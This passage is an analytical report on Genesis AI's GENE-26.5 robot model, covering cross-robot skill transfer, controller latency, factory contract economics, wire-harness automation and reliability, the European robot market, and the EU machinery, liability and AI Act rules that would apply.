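The most relevant result for factories comes from Ai and colleagues. Physical Intelligence had collected most of its shirt-folding data on light two-armed robots and none on its pair of UR5e arms, industrial arms made by Universal Robots. These are longer and much heavier, and stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge. The company's π0.7 model still folded the shirt in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators, steering the UR5e arms through this task for the first time, succeeded in 80.6% of theirs.

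π0.7 also adapted its method on the UR5e. Operators of the light robots often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but the model grasped the cloth from straight above, which suited the UR5e's longer arms. The model did better when a separate image generator gave it a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

This is good evidence that a skill can move from a cheap laboratory robot to an industrial arm. But π0.7 had already trained on other tasks with the UR5e pair, including putting a bag in a backpack, so only the shirt task was new to that robot. Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60 to 80% for unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar combinations of task and robot, compared with more than 90% for many familiar ones. Running an arm that Genesis AI had never used, for a customer in Italy, would be harder.

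### Tests on unfamiliar robots

Many well-known models fail on a new robot without fine-tuning. *LAP* (2026), which proposes a training method to correct this, tested several on different arms. OpenVLA, MolmoAct and the basic version of Physical Intelligence's earlier model π0.5 produced no meaningful movement on any of the robots. X-VLA moved smoothly and sometimes approached the object, but never lined up the gripper well enough to pick it up. When told to take a tissue, a reproduction of the still older π0 often overshot and grabbed the box.

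Models built to transfer between robots do better, but their results vary. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) took a model trained on a six-joint UR3, a small Universal Robots arm, and ran it on a seven-joint Flexiv arm. *Grounded World Model* (2026) moved from Franka's Panda arm to an xArm6. *One Policy, Many Embodiments* (2026) replaced ALOHA with ARX arms in the RoboTwin simulator. In the same simulator, the Qwen team replaced its version of ALOHA with three other robots and ran the same test on π0.5.

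| Test | Original robot | New robot | Success on original | Success on new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VLMs are Native Action Models* | UR3 | Flexiv | 63.9% | 62.2% |
| *Grounded World Model* | Panda | xArm6 | 87% | 83% |
| *One Policy, Many Embodiments* | ALOHA | ARX | about 89% | 35.0% |
| *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* | ALOHA | ARX, UR5 and Panda | about 61–64% | 23.9% |
| π0.5 in the Qwen team's test | ALOHA | ARX, UR5 and Panda | 47.9% | 7.5% |

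(For the last two rows, the figures on the original robot come from a companion test with the same training data and similarly varied scenes.)

The UR3 result is the most encouraging. The percentages fit 30 attempts at each of six tasks, and if so, the two arms never differed by more than one success on any task. However, the researchers left out the external camera, which removed one difference between the two set-ups. In the xArm6 test, the model chose among candidate movements by predicting their outcomes, rather than inventing its own. To supply the candidates, the researchers first recorded 12 movements on the new arm, which is still very little preparation.

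*One Policy, Many Embodiments* kept the scenes, objects, camera positions and starting hand positions the same, so the fall from 89% to 35% comes from the change of robot alone. *PointPilot* (2026) made the same change from ALOHA to ARX in the same simulator, on eight tasks, and lost only 10.4 percentage points. Its model predicts how the object should move, and separate software works out how the arm can produce that motion. The task sets and training differed, so the method may not explain the whole gap between the two results.

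A robot's appearance seems to matter a great deal. In the *PointPilot* tests, X-VLA lost 11.4 points on the ARX arms but 64.7 on Piper arms, which look less like ALOHA. *PointPilot* lost 16.6 on Piper, probably because it relies less on how the robot looks. If GENE-26.5 behaved more like X-VLA, it might run one customer's arms quite well and be useless on another's, and neither Genesis AI nor the customer could be sure before trying it.

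Researchers also disagree about the best form of command. The Qwen team credits much of its model's improvement over π0.5 to describing hand movements relative to the camera. Ai and colleagues sent joint commands in their transfer tests because controlling hand position had not noticeably helped their earlier models.

Nearly all of these tests used simple grippers. The main exception was Apollo, a robot with five-fingered hands, and Google DeepMind's transfer method helped it least. The results give little evidence of whether a model could move from one maker's five-fingered hand to another's, or from such a hand to a gripper.

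### The controller that Genesis AI replaced

Genesis AI had already run another company's hardware by May, though only in a narrow sense. Its two robot arms came from a supplier it does not name, but Genesis AI replaced the supplier's controller with its own, so the arms were not quite the same product other customers would have.

The new controller runs 500 times a second and sends its commands over EtherCAT, a network for fast machine control. It runs on processor cores reserved for it, so other software cannot delay it. It uses impedance control, which makes an arm behave as if a spring connected it to its target, so the arm gives way a little when it touches something.

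The company published two comparisons of the new controller with the supplier's. When the arm traced a circle 15 cm across in four seconds, the average tracking error fell from about 20 mm to 2 mm. When a single joint swung back and forth, the delay fell from about 80 milliseconds to 9, and further tuning could cut it to about 3.

A short calculation connects these figures. The hand travels around the circle at

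$$v = \frac{\pi \times 150\ \text{mm}}{4\ \text{s}} \approx 118\ \text{mm/s}$$

A delay of 80 milliseconds would put the hand about 9 mm behind its target ($118 \times 0.080 \approx 9.4$), and a delay of 9 milliseconds would put it about 1 mm behind. Delay might therefore account for roughly half of the error with either controller. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from separate tests, and a single joint may respond differently from a whole arm.

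An error of 20 mm is poor for such a slow movement. The supplier's arm may have been a light research model, or its controller may have had very soft settings. A good factory robot follows its path far more closely when running a stored program, so Genesis AI would probably gain less by replacing that robot's controller.

Delay also matters little when a robot follows a stored path. A robot applying sealant to a car door can move 80 milliseconds late and still put the sealant in the right place. The delay becomes a problem when the robot has to react, for example when a cable springs back or a part slips. A factory would buy a model like GENE-26.5 to handle these situations.

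Delay is a bigger problem for Genesis AI because it relies on recordings of people. Teleoperation data include the robot's lag, so a model trained on them learns to account for it, but human recordings contain no such lag. Engineers can add artificial delays during training, but Genesis AI argues that real ones are hard to imitate because they change with the arm's position, speed and load, and with what it is touching. The company prefers to make the delay so small that the model doesn't need to account for it.

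### If the customer keeps its controller

A customer may well refuse to let Genesis AI replace its robots' controllers. A robot's controller stores its programs, communicates with the rest of the production line and enforces limits on speed and force. If Genesis AI replaced it, the customer would have to retest the installation and settle who was responsible for it.

The large robot makers offer a less drastic option, an interface that lets an outside computer guide the robot while it is moving, typically with an update every few milliseconds. ABB's is called Externally Guided Motion, KUKA's is Robot Sensor Interface, Fanuc's is Stream Motion and Universal Robots' is Real-Time Data Exchange. The maker's controller still drives the motors and can stop the robot if a command exceeds its limits. Some of these interfaces cost extra, and a customer with older robots may not be able to add them.

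GENE-26.5 could probably steer many industrial robots this way. But Genesis AI would normally give up direct control of the motors, and therefore some control over how softly the arm responds to contact. A robot may also accept a new target every 4 milliseconds but take several times as long to follow it, because its controller smooths the movement first.

The easiest way to reduce the error caused by a delay is to slow the robot down. At a quarter of the speed in the circle test, an 80-millisecond delay puts the hand only about 2.4 mm behind. But the job then takes up to four times as long, and a slipping part still falls at the same speed.

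Physical Intelligence's results suggest that some useful work can tolerate a slow connection. At 20 commands a second, a hand moving at 118 mm per second travels about 6 mm between commands, yet π0.7 still folded shirts with a simple controller on each arm. Ai and colleagues also trained the model with simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds. But those delays represent the time the model needs to compute its next movements, while Genesis AI measured how long the arm took to follow a command.

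Folding a shirt also tolerates a 6 mm error that would make a connector miss its socket. And π0.7 learned from a great deal of robot data that already included the robots' delays. If a customer kept its own controller, Genesis AI might have to record more data on the customer's robot to make up for the lag, which would take away part of the advantage of learning from people.

### A human-like hand or a model for any robot

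Genesis AI's technical method is in tension with its claim to Reuters. The method relies on a robot hand that matches the glove and the human hand as closely as possible. Most industrial robots have a gripper, a suction cup or a tool for one job, so a model that runs a wide range of them has to work without that close match.

Genesis AI argues that the matched hand produces a better model. In its press release, the company says that it has closed the embodiment gap, the difference between human and robot bodies that makes human movements hard to copy, and that it can therefore use human data "more effectively than any other company". i-SCOOP, citing an interview with TechCrunch, reports that Zhou still regarded the model as the goal but had concluded that the company needed to make the hardware too. If so, the hand could be a way to teach the model skills that it would later use on other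 machines. Human recordings are also not specific to any robot maker, since none comes from an ABB or a KUKA arm.

There is something to this argument. The Qwen team has shown how to turn human recordings into training data for ordinary grippers. It started with 1,933 hours of video from head-mounted cameras and produced about 24,800 hours of synthetic demonstrations for 15 two-armed robots. The software treats the tip of the thumb as one jaw of the gripper. For the other jaw it uses a point between the tips of the index and middle fingers:

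$$k_{\text{jaw}} = 0.7\,k_{\text{index}} + 0.3\,k_{\text{middle}}$$

The distance from this point to the thumb sets the gripper's opening, so if a person holds a 6 cm box, the gripper opens to 6 cm. The software then finds where each robot must stand to reach as much of the movement as possible, removes the person's arm from the video and draws the robot in its place. The team slows the recordings by a factor of 1.7 to 4, because people move faster than robots under remote control.

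But the conversion discards most of what the hand did, including the motion of the ring and little fingers and any movement of an object within the hand. Genesis AI's gloves measure this detail, but a gripper cannot use it. On a gripper, the company would mostly be relying on information that its competitors can get from video, and the Qwen team built its robot training set entirely from open data. Genesis AI's advantage over its competitors therefore shrinks as a customer's robot becomes less like a human hand.

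Combining a Genesis hand with the customer's arm would be a sensible compromise. It would preserve the value of the glove data and let the factory keep its arms, and it fits the wording of the Reuters report. The customer would have to buy the hands and have arms that can carry them. It would also want to know how long the hands last, since i-SCOOP points out that a hand that works for months in a laboratory may not survive years of daily use.

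Genesis AI will have to solve a smaller version of the transfer problem when it moves GENE-26.5 from the hand it used in May to Genesis Hand 1.0. If the company ran the same tasks on both hands and published the success rates and the amount of new data it needed, outsiders would have their first direct evidence of how well the model transfers to different hardware. A test on an unmodified industrial arm, still run by its maker's controller, would be even more useful to a factory.

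Even Physical Intelligence, the most ambitious competitor, expects to need data from the customer's robot. In October 2026 it announced access to its latest models under the title "Frontier Models for Every Robot". Users upload their own data, fine-tune a model and run it on their machines. When Genesis AI said in May that GENE-26.5 could run other companies' robots, it most plausibly meant that the model could learn to run a given robot once somebody had recorded enough data on that robot.

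## What would a customer get in a three-to-five-year contract?

Genesis AI has not published a customer contract or a price. In May it told Marchandon only that a contract would typically last three to five years, "depending on client needs", and that it was targeting the automotive, electronics, pharmaceutical and logistics sectors.

A contract of several years makes sense because much of the expense comes at the start. Suppose preparing a robot for a job costs €100,000 and takes six months. A three-year contract leaves 2.5 productive years, so the preparation costs €40,000 per productive year. A five-year contract leaves 4.5 productive years, which lowers the figure to about €22,000. A customer with a difficult task would therefore probably get a longer contract.

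A long contract also ties the customer to Genesis AI, which was less than two years old in May 2026. A five-year contract signed then would run until 2031. The customer would want the right to keep running the last working version of the model if Genesis AI failed or dropped the product.

The four sectors would need different terms. A warehouse robot that drops a parcel can usually pick it up again, so a logistics customer can tolerate some errors. A drug maker has to show that its process still works as approved, so it may have to repeat tests after a software update. In electronics the parts are small and easy to damage, and on a car line one stuck robot can delay every station after it.

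### From choosing a task to running a line

The company's fullest description of a customer project is in Genesis AI's *Partnering with LG CNS to Scale General-Purpose Robotics Across Enterprise Operations* (2026). LG CNS is a South Korean company that installs robots and AI systems, and the partnership concerns Genesis AI's own robot, Eno. The partners plan to choose the most promising tasks, run a pilot and then introduce robots in phases. A European project with another maker's arms would probably follow a similar course:

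| Stage | What happens | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a task | The parties look for a job that is costly to do by hand and within the robot's ability | Customer and integrator |
| Collecting data | Workers do the job in gloves, and operators record examples on the robot | Customer's workers and Genesis AI |
| Fine-tuning | Engineers train the model further on these recordings | Genesis AI |
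| Trial cell | The robot does the job in a fenced-off or separate area | Integrator and Genesis AI |
| Acceptance tests | The customer measures speed, quality and failures against agreed targets | Customer |
| Production | The robot joins the line, often at one station first | Customer and integrator |
| Support and updates | Engineers repair faults, add tasks and install new versions of the model | Genesis AI and integrator |

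If half an hour of robot data and a few hours of human data are enough in a factory too, training will be one of the quicker stages. The system integrator may need longer to build a fixture that presents each part to the robot, connect the robot to the plant's software and install the safety equipment. Genesis AI expects LG CNS to do this work and to provide access to factories, but it has not announced a European firm for the same role.

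A project with another maker's robot would involve at least the customer, the robot maker, the integrator and Genesis AI. If the arm misses a connector, the cause could be the model, the controller, a worn joint or a loose fixture. The contract should therefore make one firm responsible for getting the station running again, whatever the cause.

A deal between two other companies gives a better idea of the timing. In May 2026 the British robot maker Humanoid announced a binding agreement with Schaeffler, a German maker of car and machine parts. According to Robotics 24/7's *Humanoid to deploy thousands of its humanoid robots on Schaeffler factory floors* (2026), the first phase runs from December 2026 to June 2027 at two German sites. At one site, robots will move boxes in live production. The other site will have three months of demonstrations and integration tests, then three months of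 checks that the robots can run continuously.

That makes six months of testing at the second site, after earlier trials and a partnership announced in January. The companies aim to have at least 1,000 wheeled robots in Schaeffler's factories by 2032. If Genesis AI's projects move at a similar pace, a customer with a three-year contract could spend much of the first year on preparation.

A new version of the model may be better on average but worse at the one task a customer depends on, so the customer should be able to repeat the acceptance tests before installing it. Genesis AI says each new task needs less data and time than the last, so a customer with a five-year contract could reasonably ask for the price of adding a task to fall as well.

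### Why people still make wire harnesses by hand

Genesis AI calls wire harnessing a "holy grail task in the automotive industry", and it is a useful test of what a customer might gain. Harnesses can contain up to 5 km of cable and are unique to each car model, according to Automotive World. Machines already cut wires, strip the ends and crimp on metal terminals, which is relatively easy to automate because each wire is still separate. Pushing the terminals into plastic housings, laying the wires along a board and taping them together are harder to automate.

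According to *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026), inserting the terminals is a major bottleneck, especially when several must fit into one housing with little room. Machines that insert separate wires don't work directly on flat ribbon cables, whose wires run side by side in a single strip, so moving one moves its neighbours. People still do most of this work.

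Genesis AI's May demonstration covered bundling, hanging and taping. Its description does not mention inserting terminals into housings, so a harness maker would need to see that step before assuming GENE-26.5 could take over a whole workstation.

Variety is another obstacle. In a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Márkus-Johansson describes practically endless truck configurations, each of which can change the wiring. This variety and the amount of manual work make the wiring harness one of a truck's most expensive components. Some earlier attempts at automation never got past the patent stage.

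Variety matters so much because of the cost of conventional automation. Altium, which makes electronics design software, says in *The Role of Automation & Robotics in Wire Harness Assembly* that the high initial investment suits large volumes, while manufacturers still rely on people for small batches of many designs. Suppose a machine built for one harness costs €300,000. That is 30 cents per harness over a million harnesses, but €60 per harness over 5,000. If retraining a general-purpose robot for a new design cost €5,000, it would add only €1 per harness to the smaller batch, plus the batch's share of the robot's cost.

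This is the best commercial argument for a robot foundation model, whether the arm comes from Genesis AI or another maker. But it depends on retraining costs staying low. Those costs include new fixtures and tests, which may well cost more than the data.

### Where European carmakers get their harnesses

European carmakers buy many of their wiring harnesses from countries with lower wages. Assembly Magazine's *European Automakers Scramble to Secure Wiring Harness Suppliers* (2022) counted 17 harness factories in Ukraine, the third most among low-cost countries after Romania and Morocco. When the war there disrupted supplies, BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen suffered most because they relied heavily on suppliers with large Ukrainian plants.

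Komax's *Focus on higher automation* reports that staffing problems are pushing production from Romania to North Africa. Leoni, a large harness maker based in Nuremberg, already has plants in Morocco and Tunisia. *Leoni Expands Production Footprint in Egypt* (Weber, 2025) reports that the company is adding two plants in Egypt and expected them to reach full capacity by the end of 2026.

This is awkward for a company seeking customers in France, Germany and Italy, because much of the harness work is done elsewhere. Suppose a worker costs €30 an hour in Germany and €5 in North Africa. A robot that replaces one worker on each of three eight-hour shifts, 250 days a year, then saves €180,000 a year in Germany and €30,000 in North Africa.

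A carmaker that already buys harnesses from Egypt would have to use the lower figure even for a robot in Bavaria, because the robot would replace Egyptian labour. Moving the work to Germany would also save on transport and shorten delivery times, but those savings would have to cover most of the cost of a German factory.

Even where wages are low, manual work has other costs. Komax points out that high staff turnover raises training costs and leads to errors, and that moving production further away makes deliveries slower and more expensive. Komax sells wire-processing machines, so it has an interest in this argument. But Leoni plans advanced automation at one of its new Egyptian plants, which suggests that automation can be worthwhile even where labour is cheap. Genesis AI could therefore have a customer based in Nuremberg that uses the robots near Cairo.

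### How fast and reliable the robot has to be

On many harness lines, assembly boards move past a row of workers, so every station has to finish its part of the job in about the same time. As an illustration, take a station that completes 1,000 cycles in an eight-hour shift. The time available for each cycle is

$$T = \frac{8 \times 3600\ \text{s}}{1000} = 28.8\ \text{s}$$

If a person can just manage 1,000 cycles in a shift, a robot at 65% of human speed needs about 44 seconds per cycle and completes 650. The plant could put two robots at the station, or have one prepare parts separately, day and night. In three shifts, one robot would complete 1,950 cycles, almost as many as the 2,000 a person would complete in two.

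Poor reliability is harder to make up for. A robot that runs 1,000 cycles a shift would fail 10 times at a 99% success rate and once at 99.9%. At 95%, the upper end of what Genesis AI reported for many individual steps in May, it would fail 50 times, even if each cycle had only one step.

The cost of those failures depends mostly on how many people have to wait. Suppose that the robot keeps up with the line and replaces a worker who costs €240 a shift. A technician needs three minutes to clear each failure, which costs €2. If the next station has a reserve of parts, nobody else stops. Without a reserve, 20 people who each cost €30 an hour wait for three minutes, which adds €30. The saving per shift is

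$$S = W - N(1-p)\,c$$

where $W$ is the worker's cost, $N$ the number of cycles, $p$ the success rate and $c$ the cost of one failure. This gives the following results, before the customer has paid anything for the robot:

| Success rate | Failures per shift | Result with a reserve of parts | Result if the line stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | €140 saved | €1,360 lost |
| 99% | 10 | €220 saved | €80 lost |
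| 99.9% | 1 | €238 saved | €208 saved |

If every failure stops the line, the robot needs a success rate of more than 99.25% to save money. With a reserve of parts, the threshold is 88%. A factory would therefore do best to start with a job away from the main line, such as preparing small bundles of cable, where even a robot with the success rates from May might be useful.

Retries could greatly reduce the number of failed cycles. If a robot succeeds 95% of the time, notices every failure and gets one more independent attempt, it fails both times in only 0.25% of cycles, or 2.5 per shift. But a retry only works if the first attempt does no damage, as with a missed grasp. If the robot bends a terminal, the terminal has to be thrown away.

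Failures that nobody notices may be worse than stoppages. Komax says carmakers have zero tolerance for manufacturing defects. An electrical test will find a missing connection, but a terminal that is only partly inserted in its housing may pass the test and come loose in the car. The customer would have to pay for extra inspection until it trusted the robot.

Missing harnesses can also stop the carmaker's assembly line. Ukrainian plants made roughly 7% of the harnesses used by Europe's car industry, according to research by the consultancy AlixPartners cited in Automotive World. Estimates suggested that closing those plants could cut European production by 700,000 vehicles in six months. One faulty robot would do far less damage, but a harness maker would still want spare stock and workers who could take over its work.

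The acceptance test has to be long enough to tell 99% from 99.9%. A robot with a true success rate of 99.9% has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 cycles without a failure ($0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$), so a perfect run of 3,000 cycles, or three shifts, is good evidence that the robot is at least that reliable. A perfect run of about 300 cycles is enough to support a rate of 99%, and one of 200 cycles supports only about 98.5%.

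The seller might object that this test is too strict. A robot that fails once in 2,000 cycles fails half as often as the buyer allows, but it would pass the test less than a quarter of the time. A fairer contract would allow a few failures over a longer test and keep counting failures during production, as tools wear and cable suppliers change.

### Ways to pay

With a licence, the customer owns the robot and pays for the model, usually by the year. This would suit a factory that wanted to run GENE-26.5 on arms it already had. It also leaves the customer with most of the risk, because the fee stays the same even if the robot is idle for hours waiting for a technician.

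Under Schaeffler's robot-as-a-service contract with Humanoid, Humanoid supplies the machines, maintenance, round-the-clock technical support, updates and performance management for an undisclosed fee per robot. In a separate five-year deal, Schaeffler will supply more than half of the joint actuators (the motor units that move a robot's joints) that Humanoid needs for its wheeled robots. Schaeffler therefore has a reason to help its robot supplier succeed that an ordinary Genesis AI customer would not have.

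Schaeffler has also agreed to use robots from Neura Robotics, a German company. heise online's *Schaeffler deploys humanoid robots from Neura Robotics and supplies parts* reports that the number of robots is in the middle thousands and cites an unconfirmed industry estimate of €300 million for the order. If the order were for 5,000 robots, each would cost €60,000, or €16 a shift over five years of three-shift work. Ten line stoppages cost €320 in the illustration, so reliability could easily matter more to a buyer than the price of the machine.

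The Neura deal also provides data from the robots' work for AI training. Genesis AI would want similar data from its customers. A customer could ask for a lower price in return, or insist that Genesis AI not use recordings of its production methods to help train a competitor's robots.

Suppliers can also charge by the hour or by the part. An hourly fee gives the supplier a reason to keep the robot running, though not necessarily to make it faster. A fee for each good part rewards speed and quality as well, so it seems the safest choice for the customer.

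Paying only for good parts would give the customer little protection against failures. Suppose a licence would cost €45,000 a year. Over 750 shifts of 1,000 cycles each, that is €60 a shift, or 6 cents a cycle. If Genesis AI instead charged 6 cents for each good part, ten failures would cost it 60 cents in lost fees, while the customer would lose €320 if each one stopped the line. The customer would also need a guaranteed success rate, with a penalty closer to its real losses. A young company may hesitate to offer that guarantee until it has run its robots in production for some time.

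### How large the European market is

Germany, Italy and France together installed about 37,000 industrial robots in 2025, two thirds of them in Germany. *Europe is moving ahead more slowly* (Popa, 2026) reports that installations fell by 11% across the EU but rose by 11% worldwide.

Germany installed 24,842 robots in 2025, 41% of the EU total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Germany Installed 41 Percent of the EU's Industrial Robots* (2026), so EU factories installed roughly 60,000. They had more than 700,000 in operation, over eleven times as many, according to the federation's *European Union's Industrial Robot Stock Hits Record 700,000 Units* (2026). The large number of existing robots is a good reason for Genesis AI to offer a model for other makers' machines. Even 1% of them would be 7,000, more than France installs in a year.

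But many of those robots would be poor candidates. A robot that welds the same seam all day gains little from a model that can adapt, and an older controller may not accept the model's commands. People do most of the tasks that Genesis AI wants to automate, so there may be no robot at the station to reuse. The customer then needs a new machine, and Genesis AI can try to sell its own.

The International Federation of Robotics expects global installations to grow from 603,000 in 2025 to 806,000 in 2029, and it names China, the United States and India as strong growth markets. In Germany, installations grew by only 2% a year on average between 2020 and 2025. The car industry is still the largest user of robots there, but its share is shrinking. The federation also expects easier programming and integration to bring in new groups of customers, which Genesis AI is counting on.

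Schaeffler's order forecast, which Marchandon cited as a sign of rising demand for industrial robotics, is weaker evidence of European demand than it appears. Orusov had reported for Reuters a day earlier that the hundreds of millions of euros in orders expected by 2030 were for Schaeffler's humanoid robotics business, which sells parts to robot makers. Its largest customers were in China and the United States, and it brought in less than 1% of the group's sales in 2025. The forecast also depends on manufacturers worldwide producing at least a million humanoid robots by the end of the decade. Schaeffler's plans to put thousands of robots in its own factories are more relevant to Genesis AI, although competitors have already won those orders.

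On 27 May, three weeks after the GENE-26.5 launch, Genesis AI (2026) announced that it had hired Guillaume Soulé as head of European business, in charge of partnerships and growth in the region. Soulé had led operations and business development for France and Italy at Palantir, an American data-software company. France and Italy are two of the three countries where Genesis AI reported advanced talks.

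Palantir is known for "forward deployed" engineers, who work at a customer's site and adapt the software to its operations. The announcement mentions Soulé's experience with this method, which would suit three-to-five-year contracts in which each factory has different parts, robots and controllers. It is also expensive. If every customer needs its own team of engineers for months, Genesis AI will have to charge a high price or wait to recover the cost until later tasks at the same site become cheap enough.

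## Which European rules would apply to the robots and to the workers' data?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, sets safety rules for machines. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Marchandon and Sterling report that Genesis AI expects a wider customer rollout in 2027, so most robots it supplies in Europe would come under the new rules from the start.

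### Who answers for safety

The Regulation puts most duties on the machine's manufacturer, which must assess the risks, meet the safety requirements, sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and keep the technical documents for at least ten years.

Robot makers usually sell an industrial arm as "partly completed machinery", with assembly instructions, because it can't do a job until somebody adds a gripper and a program. The system integrator that builds the arm into a working cell becomes the manufacturer of the complete machine and takes on the manufacturer's duties. A factory that builds a cell for its own use has the same duties.

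The Regulation covers software that fulfils a safety function and reaches the market as a separate product. Software that only determines where the arm moves next doesn't seem to fit any of the Regulation's product categories. If Genesis AI sold GENE-26.5 as a download, it might therefore have no direct duties as a manufacturer, although the integrator could hardly assess the risks without the company's help.

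The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation for injuries. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person could therefore claim against the supplier of a defective model as well as the manufacturer of the machine.

The division of duties is simpler with Eno, because a company that has a product built and sells it under its own name counts as the manufacturer. Genesis AI would therefore be responsible for the whole robot, even if contractors assembled it in the United States. A factory's safety department may well prefer that to a project with four companies.

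### When a change makes someone the new manufacturer

Under European Union rules, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine in the course of business takes over the manufacturer's duties for the part affected. The change can be physical or digital, so installing a model could qualify. To count as substantial, the change must be one that the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and it must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new protective devices that alter the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

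Suppose a plant in Bavaria has an arm that moves cable bundles inside a fence. An integrator built the cell in 2022. In 2027 the plant adds GENE-26.5, which sends target positions to the arm through the robot maker's own interface. A separate, certified safety system measures speed and force and stops the arm at fixed limits, which the model cannot change. The result depends on what else the plant does:

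| Change | Likely result | Who answers as manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| The fence and the limits stay as they were | No substantial modification, if the fence already contains every movement the arm can make | The original integrator |
| The plant opens the fence and adds sensors that slow the arm near people | Substantial modification, because the sensors alter the safety control system | Whoever carries out the change |
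| Genesis AI replaces the arm's controller, as it did on its own robot | Probably a substantial modification, because the old controller's safety functions disappear with it | Genesis AI |
| A learned model decides when a person is too close | Substantial modification, and an outside body may have to examine the safety system | Whoever carries out the change |

In the first row's case, a model that can choose any path creates a new hazard at a loading hatch if the integrator relied on the stored path to keep the arm away from it. Even without a new manufacturer, the plant still has duties as an employer and would have to update its workplace risk assessment.

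In a new cell, the integrator can plan for the model from the start. If the integrator's risk assessment covers new versions and a defined range of tasks, later updates within that range are changes the manufacturer foresaw. Over a contract of three to five years, that would save a lot of repeated work.

### What the separate safety system can and cannot do

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which has one part for robot makers and another for integrators. Its 2025 edition added cybersecurity and incorporated the rules on people working beside robots from a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. It also treats "collaborative" as a property of the whole application, since an otherwise safe arm is dangerous when it holds a knife. The standard is voluntary, but once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to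 it meets the legal requirements it covers.

Safety functions on industrial robots commonly have to reach "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A robot that works three shifts runs for about 6,000 hours a year, so the limit is equivalent to one failure in roughly 170 years. Nobody could establish that GENE-26.5 meets this limit by watching it work, because even with no dangerous failures, 95% confidence would require about three million hours of operation, or 500 robots running for a year. A speed limiter, by contrast, is simple enough for engineers to calculate its reliability from its parts and structure.

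If the Bavarian plant opens its fence, the limiter has to keep any collision below the force a person can safely bear. The technical specification models the collision as a moving mass that hits a spring:

$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_h\,m_r}{m_h + m_r}$$

Here $v$ is the highest safe speed, $F$ the force limit, $k$ the stiffness of the body part, and $m_h$ and $m_r$ the effective masses of the body part and the robot. For a brief blow to the chest, the specification gives $F = 280$ N, $k = 25{,}000$ N/m and $m_h = 40$ kg. If the arm and its load have an effective mass of 10 kg, $\mu$ is 8 kg and the speed limit is about 0.63 m/s. If they have an effective mass of 40 kg, the limit falls to 0.40 m/s. The arm in Genesis AI's circle test moved at 0.12 m/s, so these limits allow useful work.

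The limiter enforces that speed whatever the model commands, which is the main reason to keep it separate from the model. But it doesn't stop the model from opening the robot's hand, and the Regulation also requires manufacturers to guard against a robot dropping or throwing what it holds. In May, GENE-26.5 still failed at some delicate tasks about half the time. Dropping a cable is harmless, but a heavy part such as a gearbox could break someone's foot. The force limits are also based on blunt contact, so a robot that cuts tape with a blade would need other protection.

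Running the model on an outside computer also adds the risk that the connection will fail. Under the Regulation, connecting a device to the machine or losing a network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. If the link to GENE-26.5 fails while the arm is carrying something, the robot has to stop safely and keep its grip.

### Safety functions that learn

Most manufacturers of robot cells can assess their own machines because industrial robots are not on the Regulation's list of high-risk categories. The list does include safety components and built-in systems that rely on machine learning to keep people safe, if they have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". For these, a government-approved independent organisation, called a notified body, has to examine the design, the individual machine or the manufacturer's quality system. A learned detector that controls when the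 arm stops could be one of these. GENE-26.5 would not be, as long as it only moves the arm and something else keeps people safe.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover only software that keeps learning in use, or it could also cover a network that learned its behaviour in training and has not changed since. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, warns that the term covers far more than many technologists would assume. The European Commission's guide may help, but IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, describes the chapters available so far as drafts that may still change.

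The definition matters for GENE-26.5 too, because some requirements cover the control systems of self-evolving machines that are designed to work with varying levels of autonomy. Such a system must not take the machine beyond its "defined task and movement space", and it must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe. Limiting the machine to a defined task is awkward for a model promoted for its ability to handle new ones. An integrator could define the task broadly, for example as handling parts of up to 2 kg with a fixed set of tools. The machine would then need a fresh assessment for a new cutting tool but not for a new cable design.

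The Regulation also requires the machine to be able to keep a log of each new version of its safety software for five years after the upload. A self-evolving machine must also keep data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems for a year.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was due to add a second set of duties for high-risk AI in machinery from August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, removed most of that overlap. The Commission must now write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on reporting serious incidents and on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy.

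KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, says in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the machinery amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. The European Parliament passed the whole package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

Genesis AI's planned 2027 rollout would therefore fall within a period of up to 18 months when the Machinery Regulation applies but its detailed rules for high-risk AI may not. Under machinery law, a machine must generally meet the rules in force when it enters service, so a robot installed in 2027 would probably not have to meet the later requirements unless somebody substantially modified it.

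GENE-26.5 may not count as high-risk anyway. According to the amending law, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and a system meant only for automation does not have one. However, the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the exemption more narrowly, as covering AI that only assists users or optimises performance, provided that its failure would not endanger anyone. An out-of-control robot arm could endanger people, so the separate safety system would also support the case for exemption by making a failure of the model much less likely to hurt anyone.

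### How many workers wear the gloves

Genesis AI also needs recordings of people at work. The two published figures for its glove programme, tens of thousands of workers in May and more than 100 in November, seem to measure different things.

The May figure, from Marchandon, describes a programme with partners, and the wording doesn't make clear how much of it had happened. The November figure, which Dina took from TechCrunch, describes people who were wearing the equipment at the time. Both could be accurate if the partners employ tens of thousands of workers whom Genesis AI hopes to record eventually. Many people may also have worn the gloves briefly and passed them on. But in November Zhou told Marchandon and Sterling that some of the new $500 million would pay for more data collection, which fits a programme that was still small.

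Neither article names the partners, or the countries where the workers are. It is possible that none of them work in the EU.

### What data protection law requires

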